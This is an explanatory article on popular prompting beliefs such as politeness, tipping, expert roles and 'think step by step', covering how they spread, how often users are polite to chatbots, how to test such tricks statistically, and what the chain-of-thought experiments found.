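# Popular prompting tricks for language models and what controlled tests found

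## What prompting beliefs are and where they came from

A large language model is a program that continues text. The chatbots ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google) run on such models, and the text a user gives them is called the prompt. A prompting belief is a claim, passed among users, that certain wording makes a model answer better, such as saying please, offering a tip, asking for step-by-step thinking or telling the model it is an expert. The added words usually carry no information about the task, as when a user asks for the product of 17 and 24 and promises $200 for the answer.

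Many people could pick up such beliefs. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About four in ten said they use chatbots to search for information, and 38% of employed adults said they use them for tasks at work.

### From prompt to answer

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, pieces of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model uses this sequence of tokens to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred rounds.

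Chance enters at the picking. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", and suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 80% and "Sydney" 20%. The software usually draws at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is called sampling, so one time in five it will write "Sydney". A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the likelier tokens. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

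$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities at 80 and 20 percent. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to 94 and 6 percent, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 67 and 33 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the software takes the top token every time.

So the same prompt can produce different answers, and the differences grow as the text gets longer. Once the model has written "Sydney", it computes every later probability from text that includes that word, and a remark about the harbour becomes more likely. Each sampled answer is called a run. Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical runs on a commercial service, because the service processes many users' requests together, and tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

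Changing the prompt changes the probabilities too, if only slightly. Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zekaya karşı kibar olmalı mıyız?* ("Should we be polite to artificial intelligence?") says that anything in a prompt, even an extra comma, can affect the reply, and that the effect is extremely hard to predict. No prompting belief is therefore absurd on its face, but believers also claim that the extra words reliably improve the reply.

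### What training does to a model

The probabilities come from training, which for current models has roughly three stages.

In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of human writing and have it predict each next token. After each prediction, they adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the actual next token more probable. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that started much of the folklore, learned from hundreds of gigabytes of text. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) wrote in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that such a model approximates how humans write. A model that has only been pretrained may therefore continue a question with four more questions, as an exam paper does, instead of answering it. Users had to write an opening whose natural continuation was the text they wanted. For a translation, Reynolds and McDonell supplied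 the French phrase and then wrote that "the masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English", followed by a colon.

Instruction tuning came next. Developers train the pretrained model further on requests paired with good replies, and usually also on people's judgments of which of two replies is better. After this training, a request alone is normally enough to get an answer. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, ran on a model trained this way, and most of its users have never used any other kind.

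The third stage, reasoning training, became common after OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024. Developers give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math or programming problems, and let it write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Training then reinforces the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. A reasoning model is one that has learned through training to write a chain of thought without being asked.

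Both later stages may have made some tricks redundant. A user who tells a reasoning model to "think step by step" is asking for what it already does. The case is less clear for expert roles, but a model trained extensively on good replies may not need the word "masterful" to steer it away from bad ones.

### How the advice spread

Researchers were already using prompts by 2021. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Processing via Large Pre-Trained Language Models* (2021) describes prompting as adding natural-language text, often short phrases, to get a pretrained model to do a particular task. One advantage it lists is that the model may not need retraining. The usual method was the few-shot prompt, which puts a few solved examples before the new case. Most people type zero-shot prompts, which state the task without examples.

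Many beliefs about how to word zero-shot prompts came from outside universities. In early 2021 Reynolds and McDonell found that successful techniques had circulated mainly on blogs and social media, among programmers paying for access to OpenAI's models and players of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3. The material was already too scattered for them to compile, but they credited the essayist Gwern with the fullest survey of what GPT-3 could write, Arram Sabeti with observations on how the context in a prompt affects the quality of the prose, and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid with game dialogues that led the model through problems step by step.

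ChatGPT brought prompting to a far larger public, and people began to joke about it. In December 2022 someone posted on X that anyone not saying please and thank you to ChatGPT had clearly never seen a sci-fi movie. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* quotes the post and comments from OpenAI's developer forum. Reddit users formed communities about prompting, including r/PromptEngineering and r/ChatGPTPromptGenius. The belief in tipping owes much to the programmer Theia Vogel, who in December 2023 offered ChatGPT a tip for a better answer to a coding question. *Follow the prompts*, in the software vendor Freshworks' magazine, was one of the articles that retold the story. In April 2025 an X user wondered how much electricity for people's pleases and thank-yous was costing OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that it was tens of millions of dollars well spent, and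 added that you never know. Cumhuriyet notes that it is hard to tell how seriously to take the figure.

Some of the advice had official backing. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) points out that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested in their developer guidance that users give the model a role. A user who had read "You are a world-class Python developer" in OpenAI's own materials had better grounds for assigning roles than someone who had only seen the advice in a stranger's post.

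Academics took prompting less seriously. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) argues that virtually every major advance in capability began with careful prompting experiments, yet researchers kept treating prompting as hackery and renamed the methods that worked. One of its examples is DSPy, a toolkit for optimising prompts, which its makers present as "programming—not prompting". The paper advocates for prompting, and "virtually every" is probably too strong. But there was a real gap in the research, and for years users filled it with reports to one another.

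Those reports disagree. IBTimes UK's *'You Should Be Nice to AI'* (October 2026) warns in its headline that rude treatment could make AI agents "panic", though according to its summary, experts rate clear goals and constructive feedback above politeness. The headline of Tom's Guide's *I stopped being polite to ChatGPT* says the answers "finally became useful". The belief has also reached primary schools. In Time for Kids, a ten-year-old reports having read that polite prompts can bring well-sourced information with fewer errors. Another contributor to the same feature objects that too many polite words can confuse an AI.

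### The beliefs and the reasoning behind them

The best-known beliefs, each with a typical wording:

| Belief: it helps to... | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| ask for steps | "Let's think step by step." |
| appeal to emotion | "This is very important to my career." |
| offer a tip | "I'll tip $200 for a perfect answer." |
| threaten | "You will be penalized for a wrong answer." |
| be polite | "Could you please answer this question?" |
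| be rude | "Just answer, and try not to be useless." |
| assign an expert role (a persona prompt) | "You are a world-class expert in physics." |
| add an odd phrase | "Begin your answer with 'Captain's Log, Stardate...'" |
| repeat the question | The same question, pasted in twice |

These beliefs seem plausible mainly because of two intuitions. One is the social intuition that a model responds to incentives and manners as a person does. People easily assume this, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links the tendency to Computers Are Social Actors, a research tradition that Clifford Nass and colleagues began in 1994. It holds that people apply ordinary social rules to computers even when they know that no person is there. Some users state the intuition as a theory. Ana Riabova of the training company TripleTen told Scripps News that AI has "what you could call functional emotions"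 and that saying please and thank you is not a superstition.

The other intuition is that polite, expert or careful words tend to appear near good answers in the human writing models are trained on, so putting them in a prompt should make good answers more probable. Nathan Bos, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that courteous wording may steer a model toward more courteous, and so more credible, parts of the internet, while a snarky prompt may steer it toward the arguments on Reddit. "Steering" is a little misleading, since a model answering from its training does not look anything up. Its parameters hold statistical traces of the text, and the wording of the prompt changes which continuations are likely. Bos also offers a simpler explanation, which is that "please" marks what follows as a request.

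Reynolds and McDonell had worked out the training-text idea more carefully. They argued that GPT-3's probabilities cover the ways any person might continue a prompt, not how one particular person would, and that a good prompt rules out the unwanted continuations. A request to be thorough, explain simply and point out mistakes could produce a comic scene in which the model finds fault with everything. A dialogue between a teacher and a student implies the same qualities and keeps them more consistent. On this view, it makes sense to think about human writers when composing a prompt, without assuming that the model is like a human.

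The two intuitions predict much the same thing about politeness, which may be why people seldom separate them, but they make different predictions about tips. If a model responded to money as a worker does, $1,000 should work better than $10, and promises should lose their effect when a user never pays. If tips work through the training text, their effect depends on the sort of replies people tend to get when they mention money, and the amount might make no difference or even make the prompt look like spam.

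The training-text idea is weak because it can explain almost any result. If polite prompts do better, one can argue that courteous writing is more careful, and if rude prompts do better, that experts are often curt with each other. The idea also dates from a model that had only been pretrained. Instruction tuning pushes a model toward one kind of helpful reply and away from continuing a text as anyone might, so the link between a word in the prompt and the text that surrounded it on the internet could well be weaker now.

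Users of other opaque systems reason in similar ways. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) calls such informal explanations folk theories. It cites research on Spotify listeners, some of whom regarded the recommendation algorithm as a social being that watched them, while others treated it as a machine they could train.

### How many people are polite to chatbots

Politeness is the only habit on the list that pollsters have asked about repeatedly. YouGov surveyed more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries in June and July 2025. According to its write-up on KTVZ, *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*, 43% regularly say please or thank you, 18% always do and 17% never do. Women were slightly more likely than men to say they always do (21% against 17%). The United Arab Emirates ranked highest, at 55.5% according to Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* (2025),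 and Mexico and India were the only other countries above half. In Denmark, Sweden and the United States, more than 40% of users rarely or never say please or thank you.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, which reports that 67% of AI users in the United States and 71% in Britain are polite. "Being polite" is a looser description than saying particular words, and it is more flattering to accept.

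Records of what people actually type look much blunter. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from the Claude website, dated April and May 2026, with an automated tool that labelled the user's tone in each:

| Tone | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Blunt (terse commands, no softening) | 81.5% |
| Neutral | 11.6% |
| Polite | 5.6% |
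| Rude | 0.9% |
| Deferential | 0.4% |

A language model assigned the labels. Shao and colleagues refined its instructions until it matched human judgments on a sample of only ten conversations for each trait, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off. Because each conversation gets one label, a single "thanks" at the end may also be missed. Still, only a very bad classifier would turn 43% into 6%. The gap more likely arises because the survey figures are shares of people, while the log figures are shares of conversations. Somebody who thanks a chatbot now and then can honestly tick "often" and still have many conversations that contain only bare commands.

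Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, instead counted individual messages in ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. Their sample had 1,000 English prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025. Among prompts that asked for something, the share with any politeness marker, including greetings and praise, fell from 16.2% to 10.9%. ChatGPT's user base changed a great deal between those years, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that individual users became less polite.

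*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that "please" became much more common after the opening message and then declined again. The paper suggests that people begin as if typing into a search engine, then start writing as they would to a person once the replies sound human. That would fit the social intuition, but it doesn't explain the later decline.

People who are polite to models cite habit and upbringing at least as often as results. One developer on OpenAI's forum said it was how they would talk to a real person who was helping them. Bos calls "please" good prompting practice but attributes "thank you" to a well-mannered Michigan childhood. Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, told Scientific American that courtesy to a machine is a form of respect for oneself. Habit, upbringing and self-respect are reasons to be polite even if it doesn't improve the answer, so the number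 of polite users is a poor guide to how many hold a prompting belief.

People who share prompting advice may not be typical users. The largest change Šekrst and Karlić found was that, among prompts that set a task, the share naming the action the user wanted fell from 62.9% to 48.0%, as users pasted in a text or typed a fragment and left the model to infer the rest. A preliminary sample of prompts associated with r/ChatGPT, where users discuss and share prompting techniques, showed the opposite pattern.

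## How a prompting belief is tested and how a test can mislead

A prompting belief is a claim about answers in general, so one better reply cannot establish it. A user who adds "This is very important to my career" and likes the result may have been lucky. A test has to separate the effect of the added words from chance variation between replies, and from happening to pick questions that suit those words.

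The statistics for this are old, but people who test language models were slow to use them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that researchers tend to print the highest score in bold without necessarily checking whether chance could explain it, and set out the standard formulas for doing so. Official guidance followed in 2026. In January, the US standards agency, NIST, asked for comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, nine countries and the European Union drew on that draft for *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

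### A sound test, step by step

The tester first chooses questions with known answers, usually from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers use to score models. Multiple-choice questions are popular because a program can mark them. The questions should be varied, and hard enough that the model gets a fair number wrong.

The next step is to set a baseline, which is the same prompt without the phrase under test. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested courtesy on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, and every prompt included the standing instruction "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." A phrase could conceivably have no effect when added to that instruction but have one without it.

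Then the tester changes only the wording, which is harder than it sounds. Meincke and colleagues compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question", which differ only in their opening words. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) began the polite version with "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the rude one with "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The rude sentence is an insult, but it also asks about the model's ability, and the neutral version had no extra sentence. All three versions, including the rude one, also followed a shared instruction containing the word "please".

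The tester runs each prompt several times, in a new conversation each time, because results can vary between runs. Cai and colleagues used 10 runs per question and Meincke and colleagues used 100. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice under the same prompt. Its verdict changed on 7 of the 18 items, although the total it rejected only went from 9 to 8.

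Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of this variation. At temperature zero, a model that was right 60% of the time on a true-or-false question becomes right every time, and one that was right 40% of the time becomes wrong every time. Answers no longer vary between runs, but scores vary more between questions, and repeating the runs can't average that out. In Miller's worked example, the variance between questions triples.

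Finally, a program picks the answer out of each reply, and the tester reads a sample of replies to check that it picks correctly. The tester then compares the results question by question.

### The size of the gain and its margin of error

For each question $i$, let $d_i$ be the score with the phrase minus the score without it. If the tester runs each prompt once, $d_i$ is 1 when the phrase turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 when it did the reverse, and 0 when nothing changed. With several runs, each score is the share of runs that were right, so $d_i$ can fall anywhere in between. The estimated gain over $N$ questions is the mean of these differences,

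$$\bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i$$

and its 95% confidence interval, the range of gains compatible with the data, is

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt N}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences, a measure of how far they spread. If many testers drew fresh questions and computed such an interval, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true gain.

In an invented test, each prompt is run once on 200 questions. The phrase turns 12 answers from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong, a gain of 4 questions, or 2 percentage points. The standard deviation $s$ is about 0.316, so the margin is 1.96 × 0.316 / √200, or about 4.4 points. The interval runs from about −2.4 to +6.4 points, so the phrase may help a good deal, do nothing or do some harm.

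A 12-to-8 split is weak evidence, because a fair coin tossed 20 times splits at least that unevenly about half the time. *Calculation and rejection diverge* compared two prompts with the exact McNemar test, which applies this coin-toss reasoning to the answers that changed.

The paired design, which asks the same questions under both wordings, is weak, but it still helps because it removes the differences in difficulty between questions, with no extra work. If the totals were 160 right answers without the phrase and 164 with it, a tester who compared only those totals, as if they came from two different exams, would get a wider interval, from about −5.7 to +9.7 percentage points.

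How many questions would be enough? To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of size $\delta$, the tester needs roughly

$$N = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

For a 2-point gain and the same $s$, that comes to about 1,950 questions, nearly ten times as many as in the example. Miller, using somewhat different assumptions, calculates 969 questions for a 3-point difference. A well-known study whose results favoured rude prompts used 50 questions. With that many, the margin in the invented example would be twice as wide, almost 9 points either way.

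The 1.96 formula is also unreliable for very small tests, because it assumes a large number of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests and found that with 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained a model's true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. In the extreme case where a phrase changes none of the answers to 30 questions, $s$ is zero and so is the width of the interval, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, mostly Bayesian ones, for sets of fewer than a few hundred questions.

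### Why more runs do not replace more questions

Running the same 200 questions again is much easier than finding 1,750 new ones, and it does help, up to a point. Miller's formula for the paired comparison shows where it stops. With $K$ runs per prompt, the squared standard error of the gain (the 1.96 formula multiplies the standard error itself) is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K}\right)$$

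Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much the scores vary from run to run under each prompt, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the phrase's true effect varies from question to question. Running each question more times shrinks only the run-to-run part, while adding questions shrinks both parts.

A tester who runs 10 questions 1,000 times each has 10,000 answers per prompt and knows precisely how the phrase affects those 10 questions, but it might affect an eleventh quite differently. Meincke and colleagues found that, over 100 runs per question, "please" scored up to 60 points higher than "I order you" on some questions and up to 60 points lower on others. Across the whole set, the differences balanced out. A user who had tested only one kind of question, even over many runs, would have formed a firm but wrong belief.

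Miller works through an example with 198 questions, the same number as in GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions that Meincke and colleagues used. Increasing the runs from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6.

The value of the first few runs depends on which kind of noise is larger. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared a very large number of model pairs and found that run-to-run noise is typically larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models needed to differ by about 11 points for a conventional test to detect the difference. Pairing reduced that to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many runs reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang compared different models, but two prompts to one model should be at least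 as similar to each other as two models are, so several runs per question are usually worthwhile.

A tester should not count 200 questions with 10 runs each as 2,000 questions, because the ten answers to one question are not independent, and treating them as if they were usually makes the interval too narrow. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates two quantities that people confuse, accuracy on the questions in the benchmark and accuracy on the wider universe of questions like them. The second needs a wider interval. Prompting beliefs are nearly always about the second, since people add "please" to get better answers to their own questions.

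Some benchmarks create questions by changing the names and numbers in one problem, so these questions may be less new than they look. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 school maths problems for a small model. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The remedy is to treat each family of questions, rather than each question, as the unit when computing the interval.

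### How a useless phrase comes to look useful

Searching for a good phrase probably produces more false beliefs than anything else. Suppose a tester tries 20 phrases that have no effect, each on a different set of 200 questions, and answers change as often as in the earlier example. The measured gains will then vary around zero with a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the best of the 20 will show a gain of about 4 points on average. The tester then reports that phrase without mentioning the other 19.

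Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it occurs wherever people pick prompts by their scores. *SPLICE* (2026) describes a program that searches for better prompts by trying variations. In one experiment on sorting texts by sentiment, the search raised the score from 54.0% to 59.9% on the questions used to choose prompts, but only from 56.2% to 56.3% on fresh ones. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better. The final score overstated accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions to choose on, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

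*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the bias comes entirely from choosing and measuring a phrase on the same data. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, so it isn't learning the answers. Choosing the phrase on one set of questions and measuring it on a separate set avoids the bias. The International Network calls failing to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found that allowing for the selection can even change the verdict on whether a tuned prompt beats the default one.

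This can happen without dishonesty. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) calls reporting a single favourable prompt "prompt hacking", but stresses that a developer may just be reporting whatever worked best. Online advice is very likely selected in a similar way, since users have more reason to post about a striking improvement than about no improvement.

A tester who tries only one phrase can still be misled by splitting the results into subgroups. Suppose a phrase has no effect and is tested on questions from 20 school subjects. In each subject, there is a 5% chance that the interval will exclude zero by luck, and a result whose interval excludes zero is conventionally called "statistically significant". If the subjects are independent, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the phrase works in that subject.

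Holm's method is one way to correct for running several tests. It adjusts each test's p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the phrase did nothing. The method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *Sticks and Stones*, by Joshi, Sharma and colleagues, tested praise and threats on five 2026 models and found that emotional wording of either kind scored 1.3 to 1.4 points below neutral wording. The p-value was about 0.02, which would usually count as significant, but Holm's correction raised it to about 0.06, which would not.

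Cai and colleagues did not correct their intervals for multiple comparisons and asked readers to look for consistent patterns. Of their 54 comparisons of tone (three models, six subjects, three pairs of tones), four were significant, and chance alone would produce between two and three. It also helps to write down in advance which comparisons matter, as *Calculation and rejection diverge* did for 28 of its 40 tests, and to label the rest exploratory.

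Other errors have nothing to do with chance, such as reporting a relative gain over a tiny base. If a model gets 2 of 100 very hard questions right without the phrase and 4 with it, its accuracy has improved by 100% in relative terms, but by only 2 percentage points. The same two extra answers on top of 80 would be a relative gain of 2.5%. EmotionPrompt, a 2023 method of adding emotional sentences to prompts, became famous for gains of 8 to 115%, which are relative figures.

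The marking program can also introduce errors. Suppose it looks for "The correct answer is" followed by a letter. The model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly with or without the phrase being tested, but under the plain prompt it words 10 of those answers differently, and the program marks them wrong. Adding the tested phrase makes the model's wording a little more formal, so the program marks only 2 correct answers wrong. Accuracy appears to rise from 75% to 79%, although the model solved nothing new. Meincke and colleagues found that scores dropped when they removed the formatting instruction. The International Network advises reading the transcripts, especially those of failed runs, since an average score won't reveal this problem.

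Finally, added words may change the task as well as the tone. "I'll tip you $200 if you check every step" combines a tip with a request to check. If the model does better, the request to check may be the only cause, so the tester should compare the prompt with "Check every step" alone. Even a purely emotional sentence makes the prompt longer and adds irrelevant text, so a good control is an equally long sentence with no emotional content, such as a remark about the weather. Joshi and colleagues ran a similar control, and the result was consistent with the idea that irrelevant text slightly distracts the models. They added this control after seeing their main result and count it as exploratory.

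### When a test finds nothing

A test can find no significant effect even when a phrase has a useful one, though people often take such a result to mean there is no effect worth having. The invented test with 200 questions found no significant effect, but its data are still compatible with a gain of 6 points, which most users would be glad of. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports this limit more openly than most papers. With 150 paired questions, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was roughly five or six points.

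To rule out a useful gain, the tester first decides how small a gain would be too small to care about, and then checks whether the whole interval lies below it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such bounds in advance. It also compares the model with itself, to confirm that the method finds no difference where there is none. If the smallest useful gain is 1 point, some invented results would read as follows:

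| 95% interval for the gain, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −2.4 to +6.4 | Undecided |
| −0.4 to +0.5 | A useful gain is ruled out |
| +0.1 to +0.7 | Probably real, but too small to matter |
| +1.5 to +4.5 | A useful gain |

With the spread of the earlier example, a margin of 1 point either way takes about 3,800 questions. Joshi and colleagues got a narrower interval with 28,000 trials. They measured a difference of 0.04 points between praise and threats, with an interval from −0.34 to +0.42. That is good evidence that choosing between praise and threats made no practical difference for those models and benchmarks. It doesn't show that both equal a neutral prompt, and a separate comparison slightly favoured the neutral one.

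A high baseline score can also hide an effect. If a model already gets 194 of 200 questions right, no phrase can add more than 3 percentage points, and one that corrected a third of all errors would add just 1. The interval may be narrow because so few answers can change. A finding of little or no effect is then sound for questions that easy but weak evidence about harder ones. Joshi and colleagues' neutral prompts averaged 88.9%, which left about 11 points for improvement, though some of their four benchmarks may have had much less.

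### The pass mark

With repeated runs, the tester must also decide when a question counts as answered. The formulas above use the share of runs that were right. Meincke and colleagues instead set pass marks: the model had to be right in 51%, 90% or 100% of its 100 runs on a question. The choice can reverse a verdict, as an invented set of 100 questions shows:

| Number of questions | Right runs out of 100, baseline | Right runs out of 100, with the phrase |
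|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 95 |
| 30 | 45 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

With a pass mark of 51%, the phrase raises the score from 50 questions to 80. At 90%, both prompts score 50. At 100%, the phrase lowers the score from 50 to 40. Average accuracy over all runs rises from 63.5% to 67.5%.

All four results are correct, and they suit different uses. The average suits someone who asks once and takes the reply. The 51% mark suits a program that asks many times and uses the majority answer, and the 100% mark suits a job in which any error is unacceptable. Under most of the prompts, the real models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, barely beat random guessing at the 100% mark.

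How hard it is to meet the strictest mark, a correct answer on every run, also depends on the number of runs. A model that gets a question right 99% of the time has a 90% chance of answering it correctly on all of 10 runs, but only a 37% chance on all of 100. Two studies that use this mark are therefore comparable only if they used the same number of runs.

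## "Think step by step"

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, by Kojima, Gu and colleagues, made the phrase "Let's think step by step" famous in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT's release. Jason Wei and colleagues had already shown that few-shot prompts work much better on arithmetic if their examples include written working, but someone had to write suitable examples for every kind of task. Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step."

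People who recommend "Think step by step" usually claim both that a model answers better when it writes out its reasoning first and that users have to ask for that reasoning. Written reasoning helps, mostly in maths and logic. Tests seem to disagree about whether users still have to ask for it, largely because they compare the phrase with different things.

### The 2022 experiment

Kojima and colleagues mainly tested text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, at temperature zero. They first gave the model the prompt "Q: [question] A: Let's think step by step." The model continued the text, usually with some working. They then added that working and "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to the original prompt and ran the model again. A program took the first number in the new output as the answer.

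The baseline prompt followed the question directly with "The answer (arabic numerals) is", so the only natural continuation was a number, without any working.

| Benchmark | Baseline (% right) | With the phrase (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (word problems with several steps) | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (harder school word problems) | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) | 22.4 | 33.5 |
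| SVAMP (word problems) | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| SingleEq (easier word problems) | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| AddSub (addition and subtraction) | 72.2 | 69.6 |

The phrase made little difference on SingleEq and AddSub, which don't need multi-step calculation. Eight worked examples worked better than the phrase, with 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. The phrase didn't help small models, but it produced similar gains in PaLM, a much larger Google model, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

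Answer formatting probably inflated some of the gains outside arithmetic. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, the phrase raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. Guessing would get about half of these right, so a score of 12.7% probably means that most baseline replies were in a form the program couldn't mark. When Kojima and colleagues ended the prompt with a plain "The answer is" instead, the gain disappeared, with accuracy at 54.3% without the phrase and 52.3% with it. A puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it had the same formatting problem, but the phrase still raised accuracy from 53.8% to 87.8% after the change.

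Kojima and colleagues also tried 16 different wordings on MultiArith. A selection:

| Text after "A:" | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7 |
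| (baseline) | 17.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |

All nine wordings that prompt the model to show its working scored at least 45.7%, while the other seven stayed close to the baseline or fell below it. "First," does nearly as well as "Let's think step by step", presumably because the model naturally follows it with a first step. The 1.4-point gap between them could easily be chance on MultiArith's 600 problems, and picking the best of 16 wordings inflates the winner's score. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for getting the model to write out its working, but very weak evidence for choosing this wording over similar ones. The remark about the beautiful day serves as a control of the kind described earlier, and it shows that extra text alone didn't help.

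### Why writing out the steps can help

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. The text passes through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. A model that answers immediately must fit the whole calculation into one pass. If it writes something else first, it gets more passes in a row and can store intermediate results in the text.

A short problem might read, "A school buys 23 boxes of 17 pens each, gives away 148 pens and shares the rest equally among 9 classes. How many pens does each class get?"

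If the prompt ends with "The answer is", the next token has to be 27 for the answer to be correct. The number of pens bought (391) and the number left over (243) aren't in the text, so the model's layers would have to multiply, subtract and divide in a single pass while holding both numbers internally. If that fails, the model will probably write a plausible number instead, such as 25 or 30.

With working, the model can write:

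- 23 × 17 = 391
- 391 − 148 = 243
- 243 ÷ 9 = 27

By the time the model gets to 243, it only needs to do one subtraction, and both numbers are already in the text. It could also split the multiplication into 230 + 161. If the model has 80 layers (an invented but realistic figure), 20 tokens of working allow up to 1,600 more layers of computation in sequence before the answer.

Written steps can also go wrong. If the model writes 381 for the first product, it may do everything else correctly and still end up with 25.9 pens. If each of the three steps is right 95% of the time and nothing catches the errors, the answer is right about 86% of the time. Kojima and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes reached the right answer, then kept writing and changed it to a wrong one.

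This account implies that the working has to come before the answer. For example, in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, a problem about mixing fruit drinks. Its reply opened with the wrong answer, "16 liters". The working that followed reached the correct answer, 15, but then continued through several false steps and returned to 16.

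Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, directly tested the order of reasoning and answer. They used diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and can fill them in any order, so they may fill in the answer before the reasoning even when the answer appears last. On 640 multiple-choice maths questions, the researchers kept the answer blank until about halfway through generation. For comparison, they held back one word of the reasoning for just as long. All three models were more accurate when the answer was held back than when the word was, by 2.5, 2.2 and 13.9 points.

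The phrase itself lowered accuracy somewhat in these models. On 1,069 GSM8K questions, LLaDA-8B scored 76.9% with a prompt that only allowed reasoning and 74.3% when "Let's think step by step" was added. The share of replies that gave the answer before most of the reasoning rose from 15.9% to 24.5%. When Yeom and colleagues made the model fill in the blanks roughly from left to right, it scored 82.5% without the phrase and 83.2% with it, a difference that chance could explain.

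### Which tasks benefit

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest survey of where written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), helps. Of the 4,642 conference papers it reviewed, 110 compared written reasoning with direct answers, giving 1,218 comparisons in all. Written reasoning raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or following a series of swaps), 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. Across all other kinds of task, the average rose from 56.1% to 56.8%. Sprague and colleagues don't count this last gain as a success, because written reasoning uses far more computation than a direct answer and other uses of that computation might do as well.

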